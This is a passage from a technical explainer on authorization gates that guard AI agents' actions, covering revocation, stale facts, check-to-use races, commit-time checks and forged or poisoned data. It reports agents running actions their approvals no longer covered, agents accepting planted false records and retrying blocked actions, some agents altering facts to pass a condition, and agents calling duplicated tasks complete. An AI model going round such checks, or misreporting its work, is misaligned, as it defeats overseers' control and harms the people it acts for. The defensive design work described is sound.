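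Parakhin compares four ways of making that happen. The simulated agent performs 100 operations per tick (the simulator's unit of time), and the authority revokes the agent's credential at the start.

| Method | Limit on unauthorised operations | Settings | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority pushes the revocation to every agent | speed × network delay | delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| The agent checks at intervals | speed × (network delay + check interval) | check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
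| The credential expires after a fixed time | speed × lifetime | lifetime of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The credential expires after n uses | n | n = 50 | 50 |

Only the last limit is independent of speed. After n operations, the agent has to request a new credential, which the authority refuses if it has revoked the permission. A faster agent just reaches that point sooner.

The simulation is weak evidence about real systems because its results mostly follow from multiplying the settings together. The 120-fold difference between 6,000 and 50 depends on those settings. In a banking scenario with slower agents, credentials with a limited number of uses allowed 32 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 30 for timed credentials and 15 for pushed revocations. But when revocations are pushed, one unreachable agent can hold up the whole process or keep working with its old credential.

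The argument about speed is sound, though, and it also applies when the gate holds the copy of the permission. At 2 payments a minute, a limit of 50 payments would let a revoked agent keep paying for up to 25 minutes, which is worse than polling every 5 minutes. A limit of 5 payments lasts two and a half minutes at the normal pace, and a hijacked agent that speeds up still gets only 5 payments before the gate checks again. In exchange, the gate has to query the source every 5 payments instead of every 50.

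Parakhin notes that this method limits the number of operations but not the harm they do, so a compromised agent could use its remaining operations where they cause the most damage. For payments, this is easy to fix by having the gate count euros. It could re-read the permission every 2 minutes, or sooner if the next payment would take the total since the last reading above 10,000 euros.

### A rule for the limit

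For ordinary changes, the builder can calculate the limit from three numbers. Let r be the rate of harmful changes, meaning those that should turn an allow into a block, and let h be the loss from one wrongly allowed action. If the gate relies on a fact of age A, the chance that a harmful change has already happened is 1 − e^(−rA), or about rA when that is small. The expected loss per action is therefore about hrA. If the company is willing to lose L per action on average because of this fact, the limit is

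$$A_{\max} \approx \frac{L}{r\,h}$$

The next table applies this to the payment gate, with L set at 0.25 euros per payment. The figures are again invented. The assumptions are that an approval waits 10 working days before payment, that managers withdraw 1 in 50 approvals during that time, and that one budget change in 100 leaves too little for the next invoice. Acme is assumed to refund nine out of ten unwanted payments, change its bank account once in five years, and have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of coming under sanctions.

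| Fact | Harmful changes per working hour | Loss per wrong payment | Expected loss per hour of age | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.00025 | 400 euros | 0.10 euros | 2.5 hours |
| Bank account | 0.0001 | 4,000 euros | 0.40 euros | about 40 minutes |
| Budget | 0.06 | 50 euros of staff time | 3.00 euros | 5 minutes |
| Sanctions | 0.0000005 | 500,000 euros | 0.25 euros | 1 hour |

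On these figures, the company copies approvals far more often than it needs to, at every 15 minutes, while its hourly copy of the bank accounts is too infrequent and its nightly sanctions file is much too infrequent. Acme's sanctions status almost never changes, but the penalty is so large that its age limit is still short. The sanctions list itself changes only twice a week, so to meet that limit the gate can check the date of the latest version on the government's site and download the list only when it has changed.

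The rule assumes that harmful changes and payments are unrelated, which isn't true when a manager revokes a misbehaving agent's permission. In that case, it's better to limit the loss per incident. If the company can accept losing 8,000 euros and each payment is about 4,000, it can accept two wrong payments, which the agent normally takes one minute to make. If delivery delay takes up 30 seconds of that minute, the gate has to poll every 30 seconds. If the agent could speed up, the gate also needs a limit on the number or total value of payments between readings.

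The feed also has to be able to meet the limit. If the gate refreshes its bank account data hourly and rejects anything older than 40 minutes, it will block every payment for the last 20 minutes of each hour. A faster feed or a direct query before each payment would solve the problem. Raising the limit to suit the feed would also stop the blocking, but it would mean accepting a larger loss.

Even a fact within its age limit can change after the gate has read it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of an approved trading order that is still waiting in a queue when the agent's trading limit falls.

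## Checking at the moment the action takes effect

The check-to-use gap is the time between the gate's check and the action taking effect. In Shajari's example, the trading order waits in a queue during this gap. A payment may wait for a manager or for the bank's computers.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong in that time. A team has a limit of 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each propose a transfer of 1 credit. The gate checks the first transfer, reads a total of 9 and allows it. Before that transfer takes effect, the gate checks the second, reads 9 again and allows it too. Both transfers take effect, and spending reaches 11.

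A stricter limit on the age of readings wouldn't have helped, because each reading was correct when the gate took it. A database that only checks for transfers touching the same account would also miss the problem, since one transfer comes out of Alice's account and the other out of Bob's.

The overspend grows with more agents. Peng and Wu ran 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. Their policy engine, Cedar, took the running total from the calling program, and on average about 81 transfers went through.

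### Shortening the gap

Agents tend to have a long gap between checking a fact and acting on it, because the model has to read one result and then write the next tool call. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test set for this problem. They called it TOCTOU-Bench, after "time of check to time of use", the security engineers' name for the fault. They kept the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

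Three defences were tested on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage check-then-act plans cut the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It used only the tools' descriptions, not the request. Fusing two tools into one call, so that the second runs straight after the first, cut the average gap between them in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

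With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. If other people change a record at random about once a minute, the chance of a change falling in the gap drops from about 2.9% to 0.13%. This is a large improvement against accidental changes, but it helps much less against an attacker who can see what the agent is doing and time a change to fall in the gap.

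### Doing the check and the effect in one step

To close the gap completely, the system that applies the action has to test the condition as part of applying it. Most databases can do this with a conditional write. For the team's budget, it could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET spent = spent + 1
WHERE team = 'research' AND spent + 1 <= 10;
```

The database tests the last line and changes the total as one indivisible step. One of the two transfers raises the total to 10. The other then finds no row that meets the condition, so the database changes nothing and reports zero rows updated, which the gate treats as a block. (The transfer itself has to be part of the same transaction, so that the money moves only if the total does.)

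This is enough when all the facts are in one record. Peng and Wu built MasuGate for rules that depend on several records. Each service that holds facts declares which part of its data a fact or action involves, under a name such as "team-budget:research". Before an action, MasuGate locks every part that the rule reads or the action changes. It then evaluates the rule, applies the action if the rule allows it, and releases the locks. Other teams' transfers continue while the locks are held. In the test with 256 transfers, exactly 50 went through.

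A single lock over the whole system would be just as safe but can be much slower. When each transfer involved 10 milliseconds of work, MasuGate handled 86 transfers a second and the single lock handled 53. Without that work, the single lock was somewhat faster because MasuGate does more bookkeeping.

Locks don't suit a transfer that waits hours for a manager's approval, because everyone else who needs the budget would have to wait too. The gate could release the lock and evaluate the rule again when the manager answers. This is safe, but the budget may be spent by then. In Peng and Wu's test, where other transfers competed for the same budget, every approval handled this way came too late.

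A reservation avoids this. When the request goes to the manager, the gate subtracts the amount from what others can spend, and it returns the amount if the manager refuses. Reservations saved every approval in the test, and the gate immediately refused competing transfers. But the money sits idle while the manager decides, and the prototype slowed down under load. With 64 teams, 12% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval wait, compared with 18% when the gate evaluated the rule again instead.

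The best evidence that the single step matters comes from Peng and Wu's simulation of a purchasing department, which tested both MasuGate and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit counts each agent's daily costs with its own counter, which checks the limit and records the cost in one step, and no agent exceeded that limit. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock before the purchase reached the database, and in every run one team and one stock item exceeded their limits. On average, the toolkit completed 71.6 purchases, 12.6 of which relied on facts that had changed, while MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid. The simulation sent half the purchases to the same popular teams and items, so an ordinary company would probably see fewer conflicts.

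MasuGate protects only what passes through it. If a finance clerk edits the ledger directly, or a service's author forgets to declare that an action affects the budget, two payments can still spend the same money.

### Checking the approval again

A database can guard a budget it holds, but an approval is often stored in a different system from the thing it approves. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares to deploy software and an owner who then revokes the only approval. Many web services accept a condition called If-Match, which allows a request only if the resource still has the version the client read. Here the software hasn't changed, so the condition holds and the deployment goes ahead without an approval.

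The proposed remedy is commit-time authorization. The system that applies the action must confirm, in the same step, that a live approval covers this exact action and that the facts behind the approval still hold. It must also confirm that any earlier steps have finished and that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work.

The same approval has to be live and match the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody grants approval 4 for the new version and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live, and approval 4 matches the current version. A gate that checks separately for a live approval and a matching version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8. A payment gate could make the same mistake after a supplier changes an invoice from 4,200 euros to 9,000, unless the approval names the amount.

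Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories in which an agent product ran something its approval didn't cover. In five of them, the facts changed after the approval. For example, a user of the agent OpenClaw approved running a script, and somebody could rewrite the script before it ran. In the other 12 nothing had changed, but the approval was too loose, as when the coding tool Cursor asked users to approve a command without showing its arguments. Checking again at the last moment would fix the five. The 12 also need an approval that specifies exactly what it permits. (Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they aren't a fair sample of agent products.)

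The same weakness exists in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. Its approval feature shows a proposed tool call to a person and runs it once the person agrees, without reading anything again. In tests with five models, Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts between the request and execution in 23 runs. LangChain applied all 28 writes in those runs, while CommitGate, the paper's implementation of commit-time authorization, refused all 28.

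In one case, an approval became invalid without any outside change. The models proposed two writes together, and the reviewer approved both at version 7 of the record. The first write moved the record to version 8, which invalidated the second approval, but LangChain still applied the second write for all five models. An agent that submits several payments at once can invalidate the facts behind its own approvals in the same way.

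Telling the agent about a change helps a great deal. In 36 runs where the prompt stated the rule and something changed midway, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 tasks without authority when it wasn't told of the change and one when it was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 when it wasn't told and none when it was. The smaller Gemma 4 31B still completed 10 when it was told. But a manager can revoke an approval after the agent has read its last message, so notice can't replace a check at the moment the action takes effect.

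If the approval service and the target are separate, no single database step covers both. CommitGate uses a reservation here as well. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action, and the target uses up the permit in the same step as the write. If the manager revokes the approval after the permit is issued, the permit still works until it expires, so its lifetime limits how long a revoked approval can remain usable, give or take the difference between the two services' clocks.

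A very short permit lifetime causes false blocks when the system is busy. With 16 workers acting on separate records, about 96% of actions finished before a 100-millisecond permit expired, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. The extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds. When all 16 workers held permits for the same version of one record, only one could succeed, because its write invalidated the other permits.

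### Which changes should block an action

A gate that checks again at the last moment will detect changes, most of which may be harmless. For example, an employee might add a new phone number to a supplier's record while a payment is in progress. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies how well different checks separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Its test system, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations that an infrastructure agent might perform, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. It pairs changes that make an operation unsafe with similar changes that don't.

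Promoting a data snapshot to live use is safe only if the snapshot has passed validation. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards for this operation, all of which run inside the database as part of the write. An epoch guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. A version guard blocks it if the snapshot's own version number has changed. A condition guard (their term is predicate guard) ignores version numbers and tests whether the safety condition still holds.

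| Guard | Snapshot fails validation | Someone updates the snapshot's audit field | Someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Block | Block | Block | 100% |
| Version | Block | Block | Allow | 80% |
| Condition | Block | Allow | Allow | 0% |

The last column comes from a test on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. For each guard, the researchers ran 3,520 scripted attempts, with a harmful change in 1,600, a harmless one in another 1,600 and no change in the rest. They timed every change to land between the agent's read and its write. With no guard, all 1,600 harmful changes led to unsafe writes. Each of the three guards prevented all of these writes.

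The 80% figure reflects the test's design, in which 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the record's version number. The rate for a real gate depends on how often people and programs make harmless edits to the records it checks. In a second test, sixteen programs each made about 20 changes a second to records, at random moments, while agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. At 70%, agents safely completed 78% of attempts with the condition guard, 34% with the version guard and 4% with the epoch guard.

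Zheng and colleagues also tested the guards on 3,456 proposals recorded from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B). They replayed the same proposals against each guard so that differences in the models' behaviour couldn't affect the comparison. Without a guard, 39.3% of the decisions led to an unsafe write. Each of the three guards prevented all unsafe writes, and the condition guard again produced no false blocks. The models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating safe proposals from unsafe ones.

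The condition guard also costs almost nothing to run. Its median time was 0.19 milliseconds, about the same as a write with no guard.

### What the condition guard misses

A condition guard tests only what somebody has thought to write down. Zheng and colleagues kept back five hazards that their conditions didn't mention:

- an approval that had expired
- a newer snapshot that was already live
- a password change that was already under way
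- a file that another job had just started to use
- a pool with no spare capacity

The condition guard let all five changes through in every trial. The version guard caught the first three because they altered the record it monitored. None of the guards caught the last two, which were recorded in other tables.

The version guard can therefore catch a hazard nobody foresaw, an advantage the 80% figure doesn't reflect. In the payment example, the gate can block on any change to a supplier's bank details because they rarely change. The budget changes all day, and blocking on each change would stop many valid invoices, so a condition is the better choice for the budget.

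Adding a missing condition can be harder than it looks when it involves another table. The researchers tried to stop a file still in use from being deleted by making the delete statement also check the table of references to that file. This worked if the new reference was already in place when the deletion began. But if another program was still adding the reference, the check read the table as it was before the addition, and the file was deleted in all 100 trials. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first, so that one had to wait for the other. This raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. A payment gate has the same problem with its sanctions table. The program that loads new listings has to use the same lock as the gate, or the gate can approve a payment that a listing still being loaded would have blocked.

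The condition also has to use current facts. When Zheng and colleagues had a condition guard read permissions from a cache, it allowed every action whose permission had just been revoked, even though the check ran at the right moment.

Version guards can fail if the agent supplies the version number. In the replay, a guard that took the number from the model's proposal let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while one that used the number recorded by the runtime, the program that fetched the record for the agent, let through none. The errors arise when, for example, a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If the snapshot then fails validation and moves to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes ahead.

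Phi-4-mini misquoted the version in 44% of its proposals and caused unsafe writes in 14.7% of decisions, while the Qwen and Gemma models stayed at or below 1.1%. Better models copy numbers more reliably, but a hijacked agent can supply any number. The runtime already has the right number, so there's no reason to get it from the model.

### Checks in a separate system

Many companies keep permissions in a central service, separate from the systems where actions take effect, and ShiftGuard included this arrangement. The gate checked the permission with the central service and then wrote to the database, which checked every condition except the permission. When the researchers forced a revocation between these steps, the write always went ahead, making 320 of the 3,520 attempts (9.1%) unsafe. When changes came at random moments, the unsafe rate was never above 0.5%.

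The difference between forced and random timing was even larger for an ordinary check just before the write, with no guard in the database. It let through 45.5% with forced timing and at most 0.2% with random timing. With random timing, agents that wrote without checking again made unsafe writes in up to 66% of attempts. So a late check prevents nearly all unsafe writes under random timing, even if it isn't part of the write.

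Both low figures depend on a gap of less than a millisecond between two programs on the same machine. A call to a bank may take a second or more, which leaves far more time for something to change. The forced figures are the better guide if somebody gains from exploiting the gap, such as a supplier who knows an order is about to be cancelled.

The research has other limits. Zheng and colleagues wrote both the guards and the program that judged them for the same 16 operations, and they chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes. The zero for the condition guard means that it works when its conditions are complete, and making them complete is the hard part in practice.

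### What the agent does after a block

An agent that meets a block often just tries again. Zheng and colleagues took 1,839 blocks where the change was harmful, so that any retry would be unsafe, and varied the message the agent received:

| Message | Agents that retried |
|---|---|
| The version changed, plus a reading from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version changed, plus the true current state | 26.6% |
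| A precondition failed, plus the true current state | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

Nearly half of the fall in retries came from giving the agent the true state instead of an old copy. Most of the rest came from describing the block as a failed precondition, which suggests that the small models read "the version changed" as a reason to try again. When given the true state but still told that the version had changed, Llama-3.2-3B retried 87% of the time and Qwen3-4B only 1%. Naming the condition lowered the overall rate by another 3.6 points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful change.

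Larger models seem to handle refusals better. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the four larger models reread the record after each of 20 refusals, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

The gate blocks an unsafe retry regardless of the refusal message, so a clear message mainly prevents wasted attempts. But an agent that learns exactly which condition failed may try to change the underlying fact, as the agents in FORGE's drug-safety test did. Detailed messages are therefore safest when the agent can't change the facts they mention.

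### When the target system has no conditional write

A bank won't usually accept the instruction "pay this only if our manager's approval still stands". Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, point out that engineers designed most outside systems for people, who send few requests, most of them correct. They argue that such systems should let a caller attach conditions to a write. Until these systems allow that, the company has to do as much as it can on its own side.

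Peng and Wu outline a procedure for this but leave its design and testing to future work. For the payment gate, it could go as follows:

1. In one database step, the gate checks the approval and the budget, reserves 4,200 euros, and marks the approval as in use. A manager who tries to withdraw the approval now learns that a payment is under way.
2. The same step puts the payment in an outbox, a table of actions that are ready to send. The agent system in *Cordon* (2026) holds outside actions in such a table and can cancel them until it releases them, but not afterwards.
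3. Just before sending, the gate reads the facts it can't reserve, such as Acme's sanctions status.
4. The gate sends the payment with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and return the original result without paying twice.
5. If the bank confirms the payment, the reserved money counts as spent. If the bank rejects it, the money returns to the budget. If no answer comes, the money stays reserved until somebody establishes what happened.

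The gap between the third and fourth steps remains, but it lasts only as long as one request to the bank.

A missing answer is the most troublesome case, because the bank may have paid, may have done nothing, or may still be working on the request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services with these faults. When the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models paid twice in only 0.5% of runs, because they looked up the result before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they found nothing, tried again, and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Looking up the result can prevent this only if the caller knows the longest time a request can take. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

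When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or made up a new one for the retry, so the gate should create and attach the key itself.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key calculated from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. If the program recalculates the key in a later time block, the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. A key based on the invoice number and instalment doesn't have this problem.

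Banks and payment companies also delete old keys. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that the draft internet standard for these keys lets each service decide how long to keep them. If the bank keeps keys for 24 hours and the company's payment system fails on Friday evening, a retry on Monday morning could pay Acme twice. The longest possible delay between attempts has to be shorter than the time the bank keeps the key. Once that time has passed, the gate should look up the payment or ask a person.

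Without keys, the gate can wait until the request must have finished and then look up the result. This works well if the longest delay is short and known. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Asking a person is even slower, but it is more reliable for a large payment if the person can see the bank's own records.

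Some systems offer a tentative write, which takes effect only if the caller confirms it. Mraz and colleagues recommend making this the default for agents, or giving every action a matching action that reverses it. A refund can reverse an accidental second payment to Acme, but it doesn't undo a breach of sanctions. If the bank lets customers schedule a payment and cancel it until 17:00, the gate can schedule the payment in the morning and read the sanctions list again at 16:55. That leaves a gap of five minutes plus the time the bank takes to send the money.

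## Detecting forged and implausible facts

Checking a fact at the last moment doesn't help if the record was false to begin with. If a fraudster has talked a clerk into changing Acme's account number, the gate will read the same wrong number in the morning and at 16:55. To catch this, the gate can test where a fact came from and whether its value is plausible.

### What signatures, secure connections and attested hardware prove

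A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the source keeps private and one that it publishes. The source computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed, so a successful check shows that somebody who held the private key signed exactly that message.

A signature travels with the message, so it can protect the data all the way from the source to the gate. The company's sanctions list passes through a data vendor and a nightly file that four engineers can edit. If the government office signs the list and the gate checks the signature, none of these people can add or remove a name without the gate detecting it. The office should sign the whole list, because if it signed each entry separately, someone could delete an entry and the remaining signatures would still be valid.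 The signed text also needs a date and a version number. Otherwise, someone could substitute last month's list, which is also validly signed.

An authenticated connection, such as HTTPS to a bank's website, protects only one step of the feed. The server proves that it holds the private key for its web address, then agrees with the gate on secret keys that protect everything they send each other. The gate can tell that a reply came from the bank's server and wasn't altered on the way, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because it holds the same secret keys as the server and could have written the reply itself. This is a problem for blockchain oracles, which have to pass the reply on to a contract.

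Researchers at Cornell University proposed two early solutions. One, Town Crier (2016), runs the oracle in an enclave, a sealed area of an Intel processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The program in the enclave opens the HTTPS connection and signs what it receives. The processor adds an attestation, a signed statement identifying that program. Anyone who trusts the processor and has read the program can conclude that the signed price is the one the website returned. The processor can't be fully trusted, though, because security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such enclaves.

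In DECO (2020), the person fetching the data and the person checking it each hold half of the connection's secret key, so neither can forge a reply alone. The fetcher has to commit to the reply before the checker reveals the other half. This needs no special hardware. DECO also lets the fetcher prove a statement about the reply without showing all of it, for example that a bank balance is above 5,000 euros.

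Developers still build oracles on enclaves. The security firm zkSecurity describes one for the blockchain Aleo in which the hardware signs a website's response and the enclave also signs it with a key created inside the enclave. Aleo's contracts can't check the hardware's signature, so a separate service checks it. The contract checks only the enclave key's signature, against a list of allowed keys, so it also depends on whoever maintains that list.

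| Method | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | A holder of the private key signed this exact message | The signer was mistaken or lying, or someone stole the key |
| Authenticated connection | The server at this address sent this reply | The server's own records are false |
| Attested hardware | This program produced this output | The program read a false input, or the processor has a flaw |

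All of these methods establish who or what sent a statement, but not whether it is true. A clerk who believes a fraudster's email will sign the wrong account number with a valid key. A thief who has the key can sign anything. At KelpDAO, one compromised signer was enough, according to the software-verification firm Runtime Verification.

### Suspected tampering with a sensor

In April 2026 France's weather service, Météo-France, told police that it suspected tampering at its station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket, a betting website, was using the station's daily high to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, each time setting the day's high. On the 15th the reading had peaked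 at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures, more than double the usual volume for each. One trader made over $21,000 by betting that the high on 15 April would not be 18°C. Météo-France told DL News that it filed its complaint after "physical findings" on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. Police were investigating in late April.

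If somebody did interfere with the instrument, all the later steps were still genuine. The station reported the 21.9°C its sensor measured, and a signature on that report would have been valid, even one made by an enclave.

People noticed the problem because the readings from Charles de Gaulle airport looked wrong. One of them was Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when readings there meet set conditions. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport. Any tampering at Charles de Gaulle could no longer affect the bets, but they still depended on a single station.

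In the payment example, the clerk who phones Acme is the sensor for "this is Acme's account." If the clerk takes the phone number from the same email as the new account number, the fraudster will answer and confirm the new account. The clerk should call a number that was already on file.

### A verifier that accepted a signature of zeros

Bonzo Lend, a lending system on the Hedera network, lost about $9.05 million on 10 July 2026 because the code that checked signatures had an error. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) describes how an attacker submitted a false price for the SAUCE token. The price should have carried a signature from a committee at Supra, Bonzo's oracle provider, but Supra's verifying contract accepted a signature made up entirely of zeros.

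QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) traces this to two missing checks. The verifier didn't reject a reference to a committee it had no key for, and used a public key of zeros instead. It also didn't reject zeros as a signature. Supra's type of signature, called BLS, is valid if this equation holds:

$$e(\text{signature},\ g) = e(\text{hash of message},\ \text{public key})$$

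Here g is a fixed public value and e is a function called a pairing. A pairing always gives 1 when either input is the zero element. With a zero signature and a zero key, both sides equal 1 for any message. The equation therefore held without proving who had sent the price.

The false price was about a trillion times too high, so a deposit worth about $3 counted as trillions of dollars of collateral. The attacker borrowed the money within 20 seconds. The false price stayed in place for 45 minutes, until Supra's next scheduled update replaced it. Bonzo paused lending five minutes later. Supra's corrected verifier rejects zeros and unknown committees.

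Bonzo's own contracts worked as designed. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, excluded code that Bonzo didn't own, so nobody could earn a reward from Bonzo for reporting this flaw. QuillAudits recommends tracing every price back to the code that verifies it, whoever owns that code. For the payment gate, this means checking what happens when a signed message names an unknown signer. If the lookup returns an empty key, the gate should reject the signature without doing any further arithmetic.

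### False records in a trusted database

An attacker who can write to stored data doesn't need to forge a message. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. The graph described a large body of software in about 42 million entries, and AI agents queried it to answer questions about the code. The researchers planted false entries and compared the agents' answers before and after.

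In one scenario, an agent had to say whether a piece of code cleaned its input before using it in a database command. It first answered, correctly, that it couldn't confirm this. The researchers then added records of a cleaning function that didn't exist, and the agent reasoned soundly from those records to conclude that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

The main experiment tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 30 trials each. The models accepted a false security claim in all 269 valid trials, but the questions pointed them directly to the planted claim. With open-ended prompts, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%.

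The 100% figure is more relevant for a gate, because applying a rule always involves a directed question, such as which account the company has verified for Acme. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the researchers put it directly in the prompt, but always did when it came from a tool. A test that pastes false data into a prompt can therefore overstate how reliably a model will reject such data in use.

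Auditing random entries is unlikely to find planted ones. In five of the scenarios, the researchers planted 19 entries in total, or 0.000045% of the graph. An auditor who checked 10,000 entries at random would have had less than a 0.5% chance of finding any of them.

Instructing the models to be careful had no effect. Asking a model to argue against each conclusion was useless, because it produced objections to true claims as often as to false ones. When agents could check the graph against other tools, blind trust fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%.

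Making the graph read-only for agents was the most effective defense, since the agents' tools had shared a database login with write access. This doesn't stop an attacker who corrupts the program that fills the graph. The attack also depends on a database that doesn't record where each entry came from and isn't routinely checked against the original. A company could address both gaps in its supplier table by having clerks sign each account number and checking the table against the signed originals every night.

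### Limits on range and rate of change

A valid signature doesn't make a trillionfold price rise believable. A plausibility test compares a value with what the gate would expect, and it can catch an honest mistake as well as a forgery. There are five common tests:

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit | Wrong units, truncated files, absurd values | A false value in the normal range | False blocks on rare but true extremes |
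| Rate-of-change limit | Sudden jumps | Slow drift | False blocks when the world really does change fast |
| Comparison with related readings | A value that conflicts with its surroundings | A fault or fraud that affects both readings | False blocks when the other reading is wrong or late |
| Time average | Short, moderate errors | Long or enormous errors | A lag of about half the averaging period for a steady change |
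| Deliberate delay | Errors that someone corrects during the wait | Errors nobody notices | The full delay on every true change |

A range limit would have stopped the false SAUCE price but not the suspicious temperature in Paris, since 21.9°C is normal for a spring day. A rate-of-change limit of 3°C in 10 minutes would have flagged the jump. But a thunderstorm can cool the air just as quickly, so an airport system with this limit could reject true readings when pilots most need them.

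For the payment gate, range limits are most useful on whole files. Suppose the sanctions list normally has 15,000 entries and tonight's file has 200. Each entry may be correct, but the file was probably cut short. The rule denies payment only to suppliers on the list, so loading the short file would allow payments to sanctioned suppliers missing from it. The gate should keep the previous list and alert someone. Range limits don't help with yes-or-no facts such as approvals, because both values are always possible.

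The gate can still use rates to check such facts if it counts changes across many records. If the company has 200 suppliers and each changes its bank account once in five years, it should see about 40 changes a year. If the changes are independent, three in one afternoon would happen by chance only about once in 50 years. A bank merger could also cause such a cluster, so the right response is to hold the affected payments and phone the suppliers.

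An attacker who knows a limit can stay within it. If a price is allowed to rise by up to 3% an hour, someone who controls the feed can double it in a day, because 1.03^24 is about 2.03. The limit delays the attacker, which is useful only if somebody is watching for repeated rises close to the maximum.

Rate limits can also make the gate reject correct readings. Suppose the gate rejects any price more than 10% away from the last one it accepted, and the feed fails for a day while the price falls 15%. When the feed recovers, the gate rejects the first correct price, then compares the next one with the same old value and rejects that too. The allowed change should therefore grow with the time since the last accepted reading, and a person should be able to confirm a new starting point.

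### Comparing related readings

The humidity at Charles de Gaulle also fell sharply during the jump on 15 April. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so if air warms from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without gaining or losing moisture, its relative humidity drops by about a quarter. The fall in humidity is therefore evidence that the air at the instrument did get warmer and that the thermometer's electronics hadn't failed, but it doesn't show whether the warming came from a change in the weather or a heat source next to the sensor.

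A nearby station is a better test of whether a mass of warm air caused the first reading, because warm air would normally affect both places. In general, the second reading should respond to the true event but not be affected by whatever might have corrupted the first.

An approval in the purchasing system should have a matching order and, for goods, a delivery note from the warehouse. A fraudster who controls the manager's login can create the approval but probably not the delivery note. Banks in the euro area also now compare the name on a transfer with the name on the receiving account, which could expose an account that isn't Acme's. These checks block legitimate payments when the second record is late, for example if the warehouse takes two days to enter deliveries, or when Acme trades under one name and banks under another.

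### Averaging and deliberate delay

If a reading is wrong by an amount e for a time s, an average over a longer period w is wrong by

$$\text{error in the average} = e \times \frac{s}{w}$$

Averaging dampens moderate errors. A temperature reading that is 5°C too high for 12 minutes raises an hourly average by only 1°C. But a price that is a trillion times too high for one second makes an hourly average almost 300 million times too high, so a gate that averages has to reject absurd values first. In September 2026, the price feed at the lender Nostra blended a false quote with a clean one instead of rejecting the gap between them, according to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026).

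A median over time is safer because one enormous value affects it no more than one slightly high value. It fails once false readings fill more than half the period. At Bonzo, a one-hour median would have stayed near the true price for the first 30 minutes, then switched to the false price for some time.

With a deliberate delay, the gate ignores any value younger than a set age. In February 2023, an attacker exploited the lending project BonqDAO by manipulating a token's price. BonqDAO blamed its own code for reading the latest price and said that reading one at least 20 minutes old would have prevented the attack. Its oracle, Tellor, lets people dispute a reported price, so the delay gives them time to remove a false one.

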